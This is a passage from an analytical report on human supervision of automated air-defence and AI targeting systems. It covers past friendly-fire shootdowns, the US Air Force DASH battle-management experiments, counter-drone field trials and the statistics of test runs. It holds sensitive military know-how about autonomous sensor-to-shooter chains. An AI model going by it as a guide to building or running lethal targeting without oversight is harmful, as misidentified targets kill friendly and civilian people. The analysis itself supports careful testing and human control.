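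The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest case for requiring human approval before firing, because the officer did not want to fire yet. In the Vincennes and Gettysburg cases, the person in charge had misidentified the target and did want to fire. Someone in that position will usually approve the shot when asked. A second person with different evidence and the authority to stop the shot might have helped.

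More time did not reliably lead to better decisions. The crew that fired on the Tornado had seconds to decide and the crews of the two cruisers had longer, but all three fired mistakenly.

### Crews, software and procurement

One could argue that in each of these cases the crew were only the last people to handle a fault that engineers and procurement officials had left in the system. On this view, better software would prevent such accidents, and studying the crews' attention is a distraction.

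Patriot offers a good deal of support for this. The classification problem was known from tests, the false missile track came from interference, and the automatic mode was designed for another purpose. Hawley also criticises how the Pentagon buys weapons. Officials fix detailed requirements at the start, and most realistic testing comes when the design is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to change it. During Patriot's tests, the army classed soldiers' performance as a matter of support rather than part of the system's performance, so the testers concentrated on hardware and software.

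Navy officials told TWZ that the fault in how Aegis handled IFF on Gettysburg existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. The navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the Gettysburg incident. Eyer claims that the navy's engineers delivered a rushed program in which three kinds of message could get stuck, including IFF replies and the position reports of friendly aircraft, and did not tell the ship's crew.

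But the navy says that more than 30 of its surface warships took part in these operations. A fault that many ships shared cannot by itself explain why this ship fired at these aircraft that night. It could still have raised the risk on every ship, with chance and local mistakes determining where an accident happened. Two such mistakes were the failure to tell the new watch about the IFF fault and the belief that all the jets had landed.

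The software explanation is weakest for the Vincennes, if Aegis showed the correct data. Engineers might have displayed that data more clearly, but a more accurate system would still have shown the crew that the airliner was climbing.

The army came close to testing the two explanations against each other in 2006, when it tried out a large Patriot software update with soldiers. The update was partly meant to fix the problems of 2003. Hawley, who observed the trial, reports that crews again shot at friendly aircraft in the exercise. Dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections, which had also contributed to the danger in 2003, were still far too common. The crews' training had also gone badly. Instructors completed the planned sessions even though the soldiers had not reached the required standard.

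The trial shows that this update was not enough. It can't show whether better training would have been enough, because the crews and the software both had problems. To separate the two, the army would need to run well-trained and poorly trained crews through the same scenarios on both the old and the new software. If only the new software reduced wrong shots, that would strongly support the procurement explanation. If training reduced them on both versions, that would strongly support Hawley's explanation.

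Army evaluators concluded that the updated Patriot demanded more of its operators than the army's training standard provided. The Pentagon's director of operational testing said much the same about a later trial, according to Armed Forces Journal. A system that needs more skilled crews than its owner will train has both a design problem and a training problem, so the two explanations are hard to separate, and solving either problem would help. Hawley wants the army to estimate the cost of the equipment, its crew and the organisation around them together, and to test them together, which would expose the mismatch before anyone deployed the system.

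Punishing individuals is a poor way to find such faults. The navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. The investigators held him responsible for the decision to fire, but also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk built up in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and training.

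Some remedies would work under either explanation. If Gettysburg's consoles had marked IFF as unreliable beside every track that did not reply, the new watch would have learned about the fault even though nobody told them. Engineers would have to build that warning, and somebody on the ship would still have to report the fault to make the warning appear.

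## What the US Air Force's battle-management experiments measured

Hawley wanted armed forces to test equipment and crews together. In 2025, the US Air Force did something close to this in three Las Vegas experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each lasted two weeks. Software teams built tools for *air battle managers*, who direct aircraft and weapons from a console, and the battle managers worked through simulated fights without the tools and then with them.

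DASH tested how people and software choose actions and weapons, and did not involve live air-defence firing. The weapon-choice task started with targets that were already identified. The results therefore can't show how often software would mistake a friendly transport for a bomber, or how often a crew would notice the mistake.

### Three tasks

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each experiment in 2025 focused on one of them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

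| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | Late July 2025 | Late September 2025 |
| Software teams | Four from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military |
| Operators | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable, such as attack, rescue or resupply | Choose the best available weapon for an identified target | Plan a course of action, with routes, timing and supporting aircraft |
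| Reported speed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Software under 10 seconds | Software under 1 minute, people about 19 |
| Reported quality | Software errors on par with people's | Software errors on par with people's | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, 48% of people's |

DASH 2 came closest to air defence. Its simulated fight was mainly offensive, but the available weapons included navy destroyers and the army's THAAD batteries, which shoot down ballistic missiles. A plan could need two weapons on different aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that finding such a combination is very slow.

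Sources disagree on when DASH 2 and DASH 3 took place. SIGNAL Media places DASH 2 in September and DASH 3 in December, but Air Force photographs show DASH 2 under way on 29 July and DASH 3 on 24 September. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* dates DASH 2 to August, which fits the photographs because a two-week event starting in late July could have run into August. The photographs are the better evidence. They show that the experiments were only about eight weeks apart, so developers had little time to fix what had gone wrong in DASH 2.

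### Who judged the answers

Henley (2025), who writes for the Air Force's public affairs staff, describes DASH 1 in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Battle managers first ran a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software, and an assessment team compared the two. The fixed order is a weakness, because the crews had already practised before they got the software. Practice could explain some of the improvement, though hardly a seven-fold one. If half of the crews had used the software first, the assessors could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

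In DASH 2, the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork. In DASH 3, the Air Force itself evaluated the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The official accounts don't define a "viable and tactically valid" plan or specify whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. Evaluators who know may judge the software's plans more harshly or more generously. The Air Force also has an interest in the success of its own programme.

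A technical report could settle such questions, but in January 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory's web page on the series listed only three news releases. Almost every published figure comes from a few officers, so when two newspapers report the same number, they are usually quoting the same source.

### Sixteen times faster, or 400

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), a U.S. Department of War release on the DASH 2 experiment, reports that AI tools made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

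Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the experiments, gave reporters different figures in September 2025. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the software produced 10 options in roughly eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. By those figures, the software was about 120 times faster at producing a list and 400 times faster per option. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also gives the 400-fold figure. But Col. John Ohlund, who directed the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. If they took eight seconds, that would mean people took just over two minutes.

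The counts of options don't match either, because ten options are about three times as many as three, not 30 times. The 30-fold figure may cover a whole hour of simulation and the threefold one a single request, but the officials did not explain how they counted.

A bigger problem is that timing apparently stopped at different points for people and software. The software finishes when its list of ten options appears on the screen, but somebody still has to think about whether they would work. A person who writes down three options has presumably done that already. DASH 1 has the most useful speed figure of the three, because its seven-fold gain is for people and software working together.

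### An infrared weapon under cloud

Claude also said that some of the software's options in DASH 2 were not completely viable. He described one plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for the cloudy sky. Cloud can hide a target's heat from the weapon's sensor, so the weapon might not find the target.

Someone checking the plan could easily miss this, because the target is real, the weapon is suitable in clear weather and the aircraft can get there in time. To catch it, the officer has to know how the weapon finds its target and compare that with a weather report that may be on another screen. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and expected later versions to account for such factors. For the foreseeable future, he wanted a person to confirm that each option would work and to make the decision.

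His account is compatible with the claim that the software was as accurate as people. If both get 30 per cent of their options wrong, a crew that proposes three options makes about one mistake and software that proposes 6,000 makes 1,800, so whoever checks the software's options has far more bad ones to find.

The release doesn't give the error rate for people in DASH 2. It reports that a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent, but DefenseScoop reported that this applied to one company's tool. An engineer who has seen which answers were wrong can usually find a change that corrects them, so a new test is needed to show whether the adjustment also prevents mistakes on new problems. Even at 90 per cent, a tool that produced 6,000 options would produce 600 bad ones.

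### Ninety-seven per cent against 48

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in DASH 3, software produced courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. It found that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, while 48 per cent of people's options were valid.

This compares the best tool with people in general, so luck may have raised the tool's score. If seven tools each had an 80 per cent chance of producing a valid plan, and evaluators scored 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 91 per cent by luck alone. The Air Force didn't publish the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind the 97 per cent, so it is unknown how much luck affected that figure in DASH 3. The effect would be smaller if the evaluators scored hundreds of varied plans.

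A buyer can reasonably care most about the best tool, since nobody has to buy the others, but should test it again on new problems before relying on its score. To compare the tools with people fairly, the Air Force could match the best tool against the best crew, or a typical tool against a typical crew.

Ohlund himself told Breaking Defense that the conditions were also hard on the operators. They had one hour to solve problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship or investigating a strange radio signal. The organisers deliberately put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success, but people forgot or misremembered much of this under pressure.

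The software received the same documents. The company with the winning tool had converted all the tables and text into a consistent format its program could use, so the 97 per cent partly reflects people's careful preparation of the data. A crew in a real war may not have clean data or anyone free to clean it.

Because of these caveats, 48 per cent is a poor estimate of how well a trained missile crew would do with its own weapons. The result is more relevant to a staff that suddenly has to combine unfamiliar ships, satellites and aircraft, a real problem in war. Even allowing generously for luck and stress, a gap of 49 percentage points is good evidence that at least one tool beat these operators at this task.

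The percentage of valid options may also understate how well the people did, because a crew might write down three options but a commander carries out only one. If each option had an independent 48 per cent chance of being valid, there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one of the three was, though this would help only if the crew could tell which one.

Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

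### Weather by hand, and no hallucinations

DASH 3 didn't show whether developers had fixed the cloud problem, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather. Staff instead told crews about its effects, such as a closed airfield or a delayed flight. This tested whether crews could change their plans, but not whether software could work out from weather data that cloud would keep a particular weapon from seeing its target.

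Ohlund said in the official account that weather "wasn't a primary focus", but Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told SIGNAL Media that it was important to include weather, and the magazine called it a key focus. Finney also described weather as something for the crew to discuss and work through. Both accounts fit an experiment that left weather mostly to the crews rather than the software, so the 97 per cent figure isn't evidence that the tools could handle cloud.

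Ohlund also reported that his team observed no *hallucinations*, a word that usually means false information made up by an AI system. Henley's article defines them more broadly, as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. The claim can't be right by that definition, because 3 per cent of even the best tool's plans were invalid. It is more plausible if he meant that no tool invented an aircraft or a missile. The plan in Claude's example left out a fact but didn't invent one, so it wouldn't count as a hallucination in this narrower sense. The War Zone nevertheless put "hallucinations" in its headline about his remarks.

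The absence of hallucinations is more reassuring the more outputs the organisers checked properly, but the official account does not give that number. If they checked 300 independent outputs and found no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If they checked 30, it could be nearly 10 per cent.

### Fifty hours of checking for one hour of output

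Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to check each of the 6,000 solutions that one tool produced in an hour:

6,000 × 30 seconds = 180,000 seconds = 50 hours

To keep up, the force would need 50 officers who did nothing else. One officer working alone would have 0.6 seconds per solution.

Nobody would read all 6,000 options. The tools ranked them, so an officer could look only at the top few. At 20 problems an hour, the officer would have three minutes for each, enough to check six of its 300 options at 30 seconds apiece. The ranking algorithm alone would have ruled out the other 294. If the algorithm doesn't account for cloud, all six could have the same flaw, and a good plan could be ranked 40th.

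With Claude's smaller numbers, checking ten options at 30 seconds each takes five minutes. Adding the software's eight seconds brings the total to just over five minutes, compared with 16 for people working alone. Checking therefore reduces the gain in speed from 120-fold to about three-fold. If a proper check takes a minute and a half, ten options take 15 minutes and almost all of the gain disappears.

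An officer who needs only one good plan can stop checking at the first one that passes. If the tool is right 70 per cent of the time, the officer will check about 1.4 options on average, which takes 43 seconds. This is probably the best way to use a ranked list when time is short, but it gives up the wide choice that the Air Force presents as a main benefit of the tools.

Software could do some of the checking. A simple program could search all 6,000 solutions almost at once and reject every plan that uses an infrared weapon through cloud. But somebody has to think of each rule first, and the program needs an accurate weather report. People would still have to look for mistakes that nobody had foreseen.

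Air defence often leaves much less time than this. In the earlier example of a single drone, the officer had 31 seconds to decide. Eight seconds of computing would leave 23 seconds, which isn't enough for one 30-second check.

### What the officer decides

When the officer is what Ohlund calls "on the loop", he or she chooses from a list that the software has ranked. The officer can check whether a plan would work, fix it, or judge whether the attack is right.

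DASH 3 casts some doubt on the first of these. If people's own plans were valid only 48 per cent of the time, they may not be good at spotting an invalid plan from a machine. Finding a fault in a plan is often easier than writing one, but it takes knowledge of the weapons involved. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He would find it hard to notice if the software proposed something a destroyer's missile couldn't do.

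The published results do not include the share of bad options that people caught. People did catch some, since Mohan reported that the tools gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. Claude did not say whether the operators noticed the cloud problem during the simulation or the evaluators found it afterwards. The 711th Human Performance Wing's data on performance and teamwork might include this information.

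Without that figure, the experiments can't show whether human approval improves the plans. Suppose 97 of a tool's 100 first-choice plans are valid. An officer catches two of the three bad plans but wrongly rejects five good ones, and replaces all seven with his or her own, which are valid 48 per cent of the time. On average, 3.6 of the replacements are bad. Including the bad plan the officer missed, that makes 4.6 bad plans out of 100, compared with three without review.

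If the officer instead takes the tool's next suggestion after each refusal, and 97 per cent of those are also valid, only about 1.2 bad plans remain. What the officer does after refusing a plan can therefore matter as much as the refusal. The calculation assumes that the next suggestion fails independently of the first, which is doubtful when the software has overlooked the weather in both. Review also helps more when the tool is weaker. If only 70 per cent of the tool's plans were valid, an officer who caught bad plans and refused good ones at the same rates would cut the bad plans from 30 to about 22 in every 100, even when writing the replacements.

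The operators' remarks are about trust. Lt. Ashley Nguyen arrived at DASH 3 sceptical and came to see the software as a good starting point. She said that some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Treating a plan as a draft is sensible if she then finds the other 20 per cent. But rising trust can also lead to automation bias, and an interview after the event can't establish whether she was checking the plans or relying on them too much. DefenseScoop reports that the tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident, but confidence helps only if it is higher for good plans than for bad ones.

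The case for keeping people in the process rests on moral judgment as well as error rates. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the goal as an AI staff officer that drafts plans and a human commander who gives the orders. Col. Jonathan Zall, another officer on the team, said this would free people for decisions that require moral judgment. DASH did not score judgments of this kind, such as whether to carry out a valid plan to bomb a bridge when refugees are crossing it.

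### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three tasks in an experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes six industry teams and one military team whose tools passed results from one to the next. One tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons for those actions, and a third added the supporting forces.

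Chaining tools together can compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and a mistake in any one ruins the plan, about 91 per cent of the final plans will be valid. If each tool is right 90 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent will be valid. The share could be higher if a later tool catches an earlier one's mistake, for instance by finding no aircraft that can carry the chosen weapon.

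The official account of MASH gives no accuracy figures. It quotes one battle manager, Capt. Adam Sochia, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. That gain is about the same size as in DASH 1, though some of it may come from the week's practice. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and early trends resembled the previous results, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

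A second event followed in July, according to a photograph caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley's article of the same title reports that a Space Force officer led the crew, and that software assessed the runs with and without the tools as they happened. Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention. The article contains no figures for speed, validity or workload.

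The July scenarios also changed the rules of engagement mid-fight, which is a good test of both the software and the crew. A shot permitted under weapons free may be forbidden a minute later under weapons tight, while the plan that includes it is still at the top of the list. The Air Force hasn't reported how often the tools kept proposing such shots, or how often the crews noticed.

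## What live demonstrations and field trials show

The DASH experiments flew no aircraft, so live events are better evidence that radars, software and interceptors work together outside a computer. These events fall into three kinds. In a *demonstration*, a system works once, in conditions its organisers chose. In a *trial*, testers vary the conditions and count failures as well as successes. *Combat use* exposes a system to conditions that nobody chose, but successes and failures are poorly counted, because records omit drones that no sensor detected and both sides have reasons to exaggerate.

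A published number of attempts is a better guide to the kind of event than its name, because organisers use "test", "experiment" and "exercise" interchangeably. For human supervision, the count also has to include the aircraft that the system should have left alone.

### One interception at a Dutch airbase

Intelic's interception in September 2026 was a demonstration in which the target, the reconnaissance drone and the interceptor all flew. Software identified the target and guided the interceptor, and a person ordered the launch. Military Times describes engineers in a mobile command post who could use a single panel to select and operate each component separately. The article reports a successful interception but gives no number of attempts, reaction time or error rate. LB.ua's *Нідерландська Intelic випробувала ШІ-систему перехоплення дронів і впроваджує її в Україні* (2026) credits its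 matching account to Reuters, so both accounts probably come from the same reporter.

The test is decent evidence that equipment from several makers can pass one target from radar to camera to interceptor. Because the article mentions no other aircraft, the test provides almost no evidence that the system can tell threats from other aircraft. If the mock attacker was the only aircraft there, software that labelled every object "enemy" would also have passed. The person at the panel presumably knew that a mock attacker was coming, so had little to decide except when to launch.

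Maurits Korthals Altes, Intelic's founder, said the process could be fully autonomous. He may have meant that engineers could let the software send the launch command by itself, which is easy to believe because Patriot can already do so. He may also have meant that the system would perform acceptably with nobody approving launches. The September test does not directly support either claim, because a person ordered the launch. Repeating the test with nobody at the panel would check the first claim. Checking the second would require many more runs, with harmless aircraft in the sky.

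Korthals Altes argues for autonomy by citing a jet-propelled drone that leaves a commander only a few seconds. The sequence in his test may be too slow for that case. If the reconnaissance drone flies at 40 metres a second and starts 2 kilometres from a useful viewing position, it needs 50 seconds to get there. An attacker flying at 139 metres a second covers almost 7 kilometres in that time. A force could keep reconnaissance drones in the air all day or skip the visual check against fast targets, but skipping it would remove a person's best evidence for refusing.

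On 3 July, almost three months before the test, Reuters' *Dutch military invests millions in drone software platform* reported that the Dutch defence ministry had committed to a three-year partnership with Intelic.

### Nexus in Ukraine

Intelic told Reuters that Ukrainian forces had used its Nexus software on the battlefield since 2025. Military Times reports that Nexus is still being rolled out to supplement Delta, Ukraine's own battle management system. These accounts could both be true if a few brigades started using Nexus before the wider roll-out.

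"Used on the battlefield" could mean controlling a reconnaissance drone through Nexus or letting Nexus pick out a target for an interceptor, and Intelic's descriptions of its earlier work are mostly about the former. In IO+'s *Intelic AI rewrites rules of drone warfare with unified command* (2025), Miel van den Brekel of Intelic showed a video from the country of Georgia in which one operator ran a reconnaissance and strike mission with drones from several makers. The article reports that Nexus concentrates on low-level automation, such as carrying out a task reliably and predictably, instead of full autonomy. In May 2026 Intelic also agreed to combine its software with drones from the Ukrainian company TAF Industries, including a reconnaissance model, according to LB.ua. Good results in that work would be little evidence of how well the software handles automatic firing.

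Van den Brekel also admitted that the software "wasn't good at all" when Intelic first took it to Ukraine, and said that engineers kept returning to improve it with soldiers. Companies rarely volunteer such criticism, so the admission makes the claim of later progress somewhat more credible. The changes also mean that soldiers' experience with the early versions doesn't describe the current one.

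The best-supported benefit is faster communication, which connected equipment can provide while a person still approves each shot. Anika Kempter, an Intelic engineer, said that human communication can take several minutes between the detection of a drone and the attempt to shoot it down. Suppose that passing messages takes three minutes and approving the shot takes 10 seconds. Connecting the equipment would save up to 180 of those 190 seconds, and removing the approval as well would save the other 10.

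Ukraine could supply far more data than any test range. Its prime minister said that Russia launched 2,100 jet-propelled drones in the first three weeks of September 2026, or about 100 a day. But Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so more of the aircraft that a classifier flagged as threats would be real threats there than over Amsterdam. A low rate of wrongful shots in Ukraine would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a country with airliners overhead.

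### One click at Yuma

American companies made similar claims two years earlier. Northrop Grumman's Advanced Battle Manager recommends a weapon for each target. It is an addition to FAAD C2, the US Army system that connects radars and weapons against drones. Northrop Grumman (2024) advertised the "optimal defeat" of drone swarms with one click on a tablet. The company tested Advanced Battle Manager at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona from March to August 2024, according to Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman adds AI to air defence controller for improved CUAS capability*.

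*Northrop Grumman adds AI to Army's command system for counter-drone defense* (Breaking Defense, 2024) cites a spokesperson as saying that formal testing was complete and that the army would deploy the planner shortly. The tests were spread over five months and may well have amounted to a trial. But the performance figure reported in the press was a planning time of under a quarter of a second, which measures the computer's speed. The article also says that the planner avoids friendly-fire shootdowns. To support that claim, Northrop would have to publish how many friendly aircraft flew past during the tests and how many of them the software proposed to attack.

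It is also unclear what the operator approves by clicking. Airforce Technology reports that the software continues to monitor the battlespace and adjusts engagements as necessary. If one click covers all later changes, the operator has approved them in advance.

A separate event at Yuma in June 2024 tested the equipment harder by sending up to 50 threats at once against a range of defences. The threats ranged from tiny propeller drones to small jets weighing more than half a ton. Breaking Defense could not establish whether Northrop's tests overlapped with this event. A raid of that size would be a good test of how carefully people read a plan before clicking to approve it.

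In October 2025 the army changed supplier, choosing Anduril, a younger defence company, to provide a new fire-control system for use against drones. An army colonel indicated that the winner would replace FAAD C2, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril for counter-drone fire control system* (2025). Northrop had entered a newer product, AiON, and lost. Its loss doesn't mean the 2024 planner performed badly, since a buyer may also care about price or how quickly the supplier can add new weapons. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) quotes an army product manager as saying that the competition tested the entries rigorously in a realistic operational environment. If so, the army probably has the kind of figures that would help here.

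In a seven-day trial at Yuma, Anduril's Lattice software connected a sensor and a weapon it had not worked with before "within hours", then achieved four kills in four live interceptions, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025), which attributes the figures to the company. A system that succeeds only half the time would still hit all four in about one trial in 16. The company's release, which ASDNews carried as *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program* (2025), mentions no friendly aircraft on the range. In it, Anduril also promises that one operator will be able to manage several threats at once, but the four hits don't show how well that operator would notice if one of those threats had been misidentified.

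Later, in a live-fire demonstration in the Baltic region, military operators used the system for every step from tracking to firing, according to Defence Leaders. Soldiers also tested equipment in the US Army's Project Flytrap. A photograph in Breaking Defense shows a cavalry squadron trying out new counter-drone equipment at Hohenfels, Germany, in June 2025. Who operates the system matters because a company engineer knows what the software gets wrong, which the crews of the Patriot batteries in 2003 mostly didn't.

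### NATO's experiments, from Romania to Latvia

NATO ran a series of counter-drone events in 2026. The first, in Romania in April, spread more than 215 systems over 2.5 kilometres of a coastal range, where defenders engaged real target drones, some flying in swarm-like patterns. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Experimentation to Capability* (2026), the organisers wanted to know whether radars, jammers and weapons would work as a single defence, so they did not assess the systems individually. The article does not give the number of drones flown or stopped.

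In Finland in June, the teams worked under real electronic interference, which is more valuable than staged interference because nobody can tune the equipment to it beforehand. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Advances Counter-UAS Integration Through LCI-X Crucible 2-26 in Finland* (2026) describes companies' increased willingness to make their products work together as the most encouraging outcome. This result is useful to NATO, but it does not help to choose between human approval and human veto.

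The August exercise, Baltic Trust in Latvia, came closer to a trial. NCIA (2026), NATO's communications agency, evaluated how fast systems detected drones, how continuously they tracked them and how accurate their data were. All three affect supervision indirectly, since a broken track can lose its "friendly" label. But an exercise could score well on all three even if the crew approved every mistaken request. According to Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems*, the exercise involved 650 people from 24 nations. The article describes success as quickly detecting the target, identifying it as a threat and tracking it precisely enough for an interceptor, all of which a system that attacked everything could also do.

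The largest event, NATO FUSE, ended a two-week series in Latvia in late October. It combined tests of data networks, targeting software and counter-drone defences. IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* reports that more than 30 countries and 100 companies took part, and that NATO calls the event experimentation, not procurement. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) quotes Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the command that ran it, telling reporters that "It's not a show". He also said that the organisers had brought investors into the room so that start-ups would not have to look for them afterwards. Companies seeking investment, however, had little reason to publicise their failures that week.

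One of Cazalet's photographs shows a target drone of the Shahed type, a large one-way attack drone, descending in a long glide after defenders intercepted it. Whether this counts as a kill depends on what lies underneath. Testers need to decide how to score such cases before they start counting, or "four out of four" may mean different things at different test ranges.

NATO wants its targeting software to cut the time between information and decision by more than 50 per cent, while people keep authority over engagements. Whether these aims conflict depends on how much of that time people now spend on judgment. If a four-minute process includes 30 seconds of human judgment, engineers can halve the total without shortening that judgment. But if people spend three of the four minutes checking, they would have to spend less time on it to meet the goal. NATO Allied Command Transformation also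 plans to feed the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal limits into the software. That would move some of the judgment to the people who translate those rules into code, even if an officer still approves each shot.

Brigadier Chris Gent, a NATO officer, told C4ISRNET (2026) that member states differ over whether autonomous sensors may fire weapons. He said that drone incursions had made the argument very real in Latvia, where people have to ask in peacetime whether to shoot a drone down and where it would land. Gent also told Rozouvan, in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*, that NATO hoped to pass targeting data between at least two member states by the end of 2026. If a sensor in one country cues a launcher in another, the two countries will have to settle whose rule applies. Researchers could study the effect of such rules by comparing two countries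 that use the same software under different ones, provided that both face the same raids.

Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, said he expected units on the eastern flank to have a working multinational chain against drone swarms "next year", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*. NATO's assessment of the October results was still to come at the time.

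A Latvian official told UK Defence Journal that Latvia's first round of testing at the Sēlija range, one of the sites of the October events, exposed a significant gap between what European electronic-warfare companies make and what a modern battlefield needs. This finding concerns jamming, not the decision to fire, but tests should be able to show where manufacturers' products fall short.

### India's claim of a perfect score

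India's Akashteer is an army system that combines radar data into one air picture and passes it to missile and gun units. State-owned Bharat Electronics makes it, and the army used it in the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Indian newspapers, citing the army, then reported that it had shot down every drone, a "100% kill rate".

Akashteer alerts crews to incoming threats and the crews fire at them, so the record belongs to the whole defence. The percentage also depends on which drones the army counted. If it counted the drones that it tracked and fired at, the percentage leaves out any that its sensors missed. To check it, someone outside the army would have to compare the engagement records with wreckage, damage on the ground and, ideally, Pakistan's launch records.

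Some Indian accounts describe Akashteer as fully automated, and a few describe it as launching attacks on its own. Others describe it as a control and reporting system that removes manual work. An army can automate the plotting of aircraft and the sending of orders while an officer still decides whether to fire, so the label "fully automated" doesn't establish whether anyone approved the shots in 2025. Even a true 100 per cent hit rate against hostile drones wouldn't show whether the defence also hit some of its own.

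### A ship and a snow-covered vehicle

In a test by the defence company Ultra Intelligence & Communications, an aircraft collected signals over San Diego. The company's software combined them with other data, classified a possible threat at sea and gave commanders a choice of responses. ExecutiveBiz, relying on information from the company, reported that people kept the final decision. A fast ship moves at about 15 metres a second and takes over 13 minutes to cover 12 kilometres, while the drone in the earlier time budget takes 86 seconds. People have much more time to decide about a ship, so the test doesn't show that a crew could keep the final decision against fast drones.

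In the Swedish test in January 2026, by contrast, a small drone with AI from the company Scaleout flew over a test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people set the limits and pressed a button to begin. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection and did not intervene. In the terms used earlier, people gave permission in advance and kept a veto.

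This flight is direct evidence that a system can choose a target and attack it without anyone approving that target, which Intelic's test left open. The evidence applies to one ground vehicle on a closed range. The pilot may have stayed silent because the software chose well or because the pilot trusted it, and a single flight can't show which.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose that a system completes some number of test runs, each with one chance to fire at a harmless aircraft, and never does so. If the true probability of a wrongful shot is *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, then

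probability of *n* clean runs = (1 − *p*)^*n*

The usual method is to find the largest *p* that would still produce such a record at least 5 per cent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Clean runs | Highest rate of wrongful shots still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that goes through one test run a day for a month without firing at a harmless aircraft could still fire at almost one in ten of them. Showing that the rate of wrongful shots is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without one. If one occurs, the testers need about 4,700 runs in total.

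An error rate of one in 1,000 flights is not a demanding standard. Near an airport with 200 flights a day, a system with that error rate would fire at an airliner every five days on average if commanders left it in automatic mode.

The standard is also hard to pass. A system whose true rate of wrongful shots is 1 in 1,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without one. Even a system ten times safer has a 74 per cent chance, so about a quarter of such systems would fail. To be fairly sure of passing, a manufacturer needs a system much safer than the test requires.

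All this assumes that the runs are independent. A hundred flights on one clear afternoon, with the same drone model and crew, have most of their possible causes of failure in common. If a fault appears only in fog, those flights provide no more evidence about it than a single flight would. Testers can spread the runs over different weather, places and crews, but this takes longer.

Software updates make the problem worse, because results for one version may not apply to the next. Anduril advertises adding a new sensor within hours, and Korthals Altes sells Nexus partly on its ability to take on new weapons as war changes. Cavo Dragone said that Ukraine had shown adaptation cycles measured in weeks. At 20 runs a day, 3,000 runs take 150 days, so a force updating at that pace could not finish the full test before the next change. Engineers can reduce the work by retesting only what a change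 could affect, but a fault in one part can cause a wrong shot several steps later, as the false track did in the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

### A trial that could settle the matter

None of these events compared forms of supervision. If a person approves the shots in every run, testers can't know how many drones the system would have stopped in time if it fired unless a person vetoed the shot, or how many wrong shots it would have taken. A decisive trial would run the same raids under approval, veto and automatic firing, with friendly and civilian aircraft in the sky.

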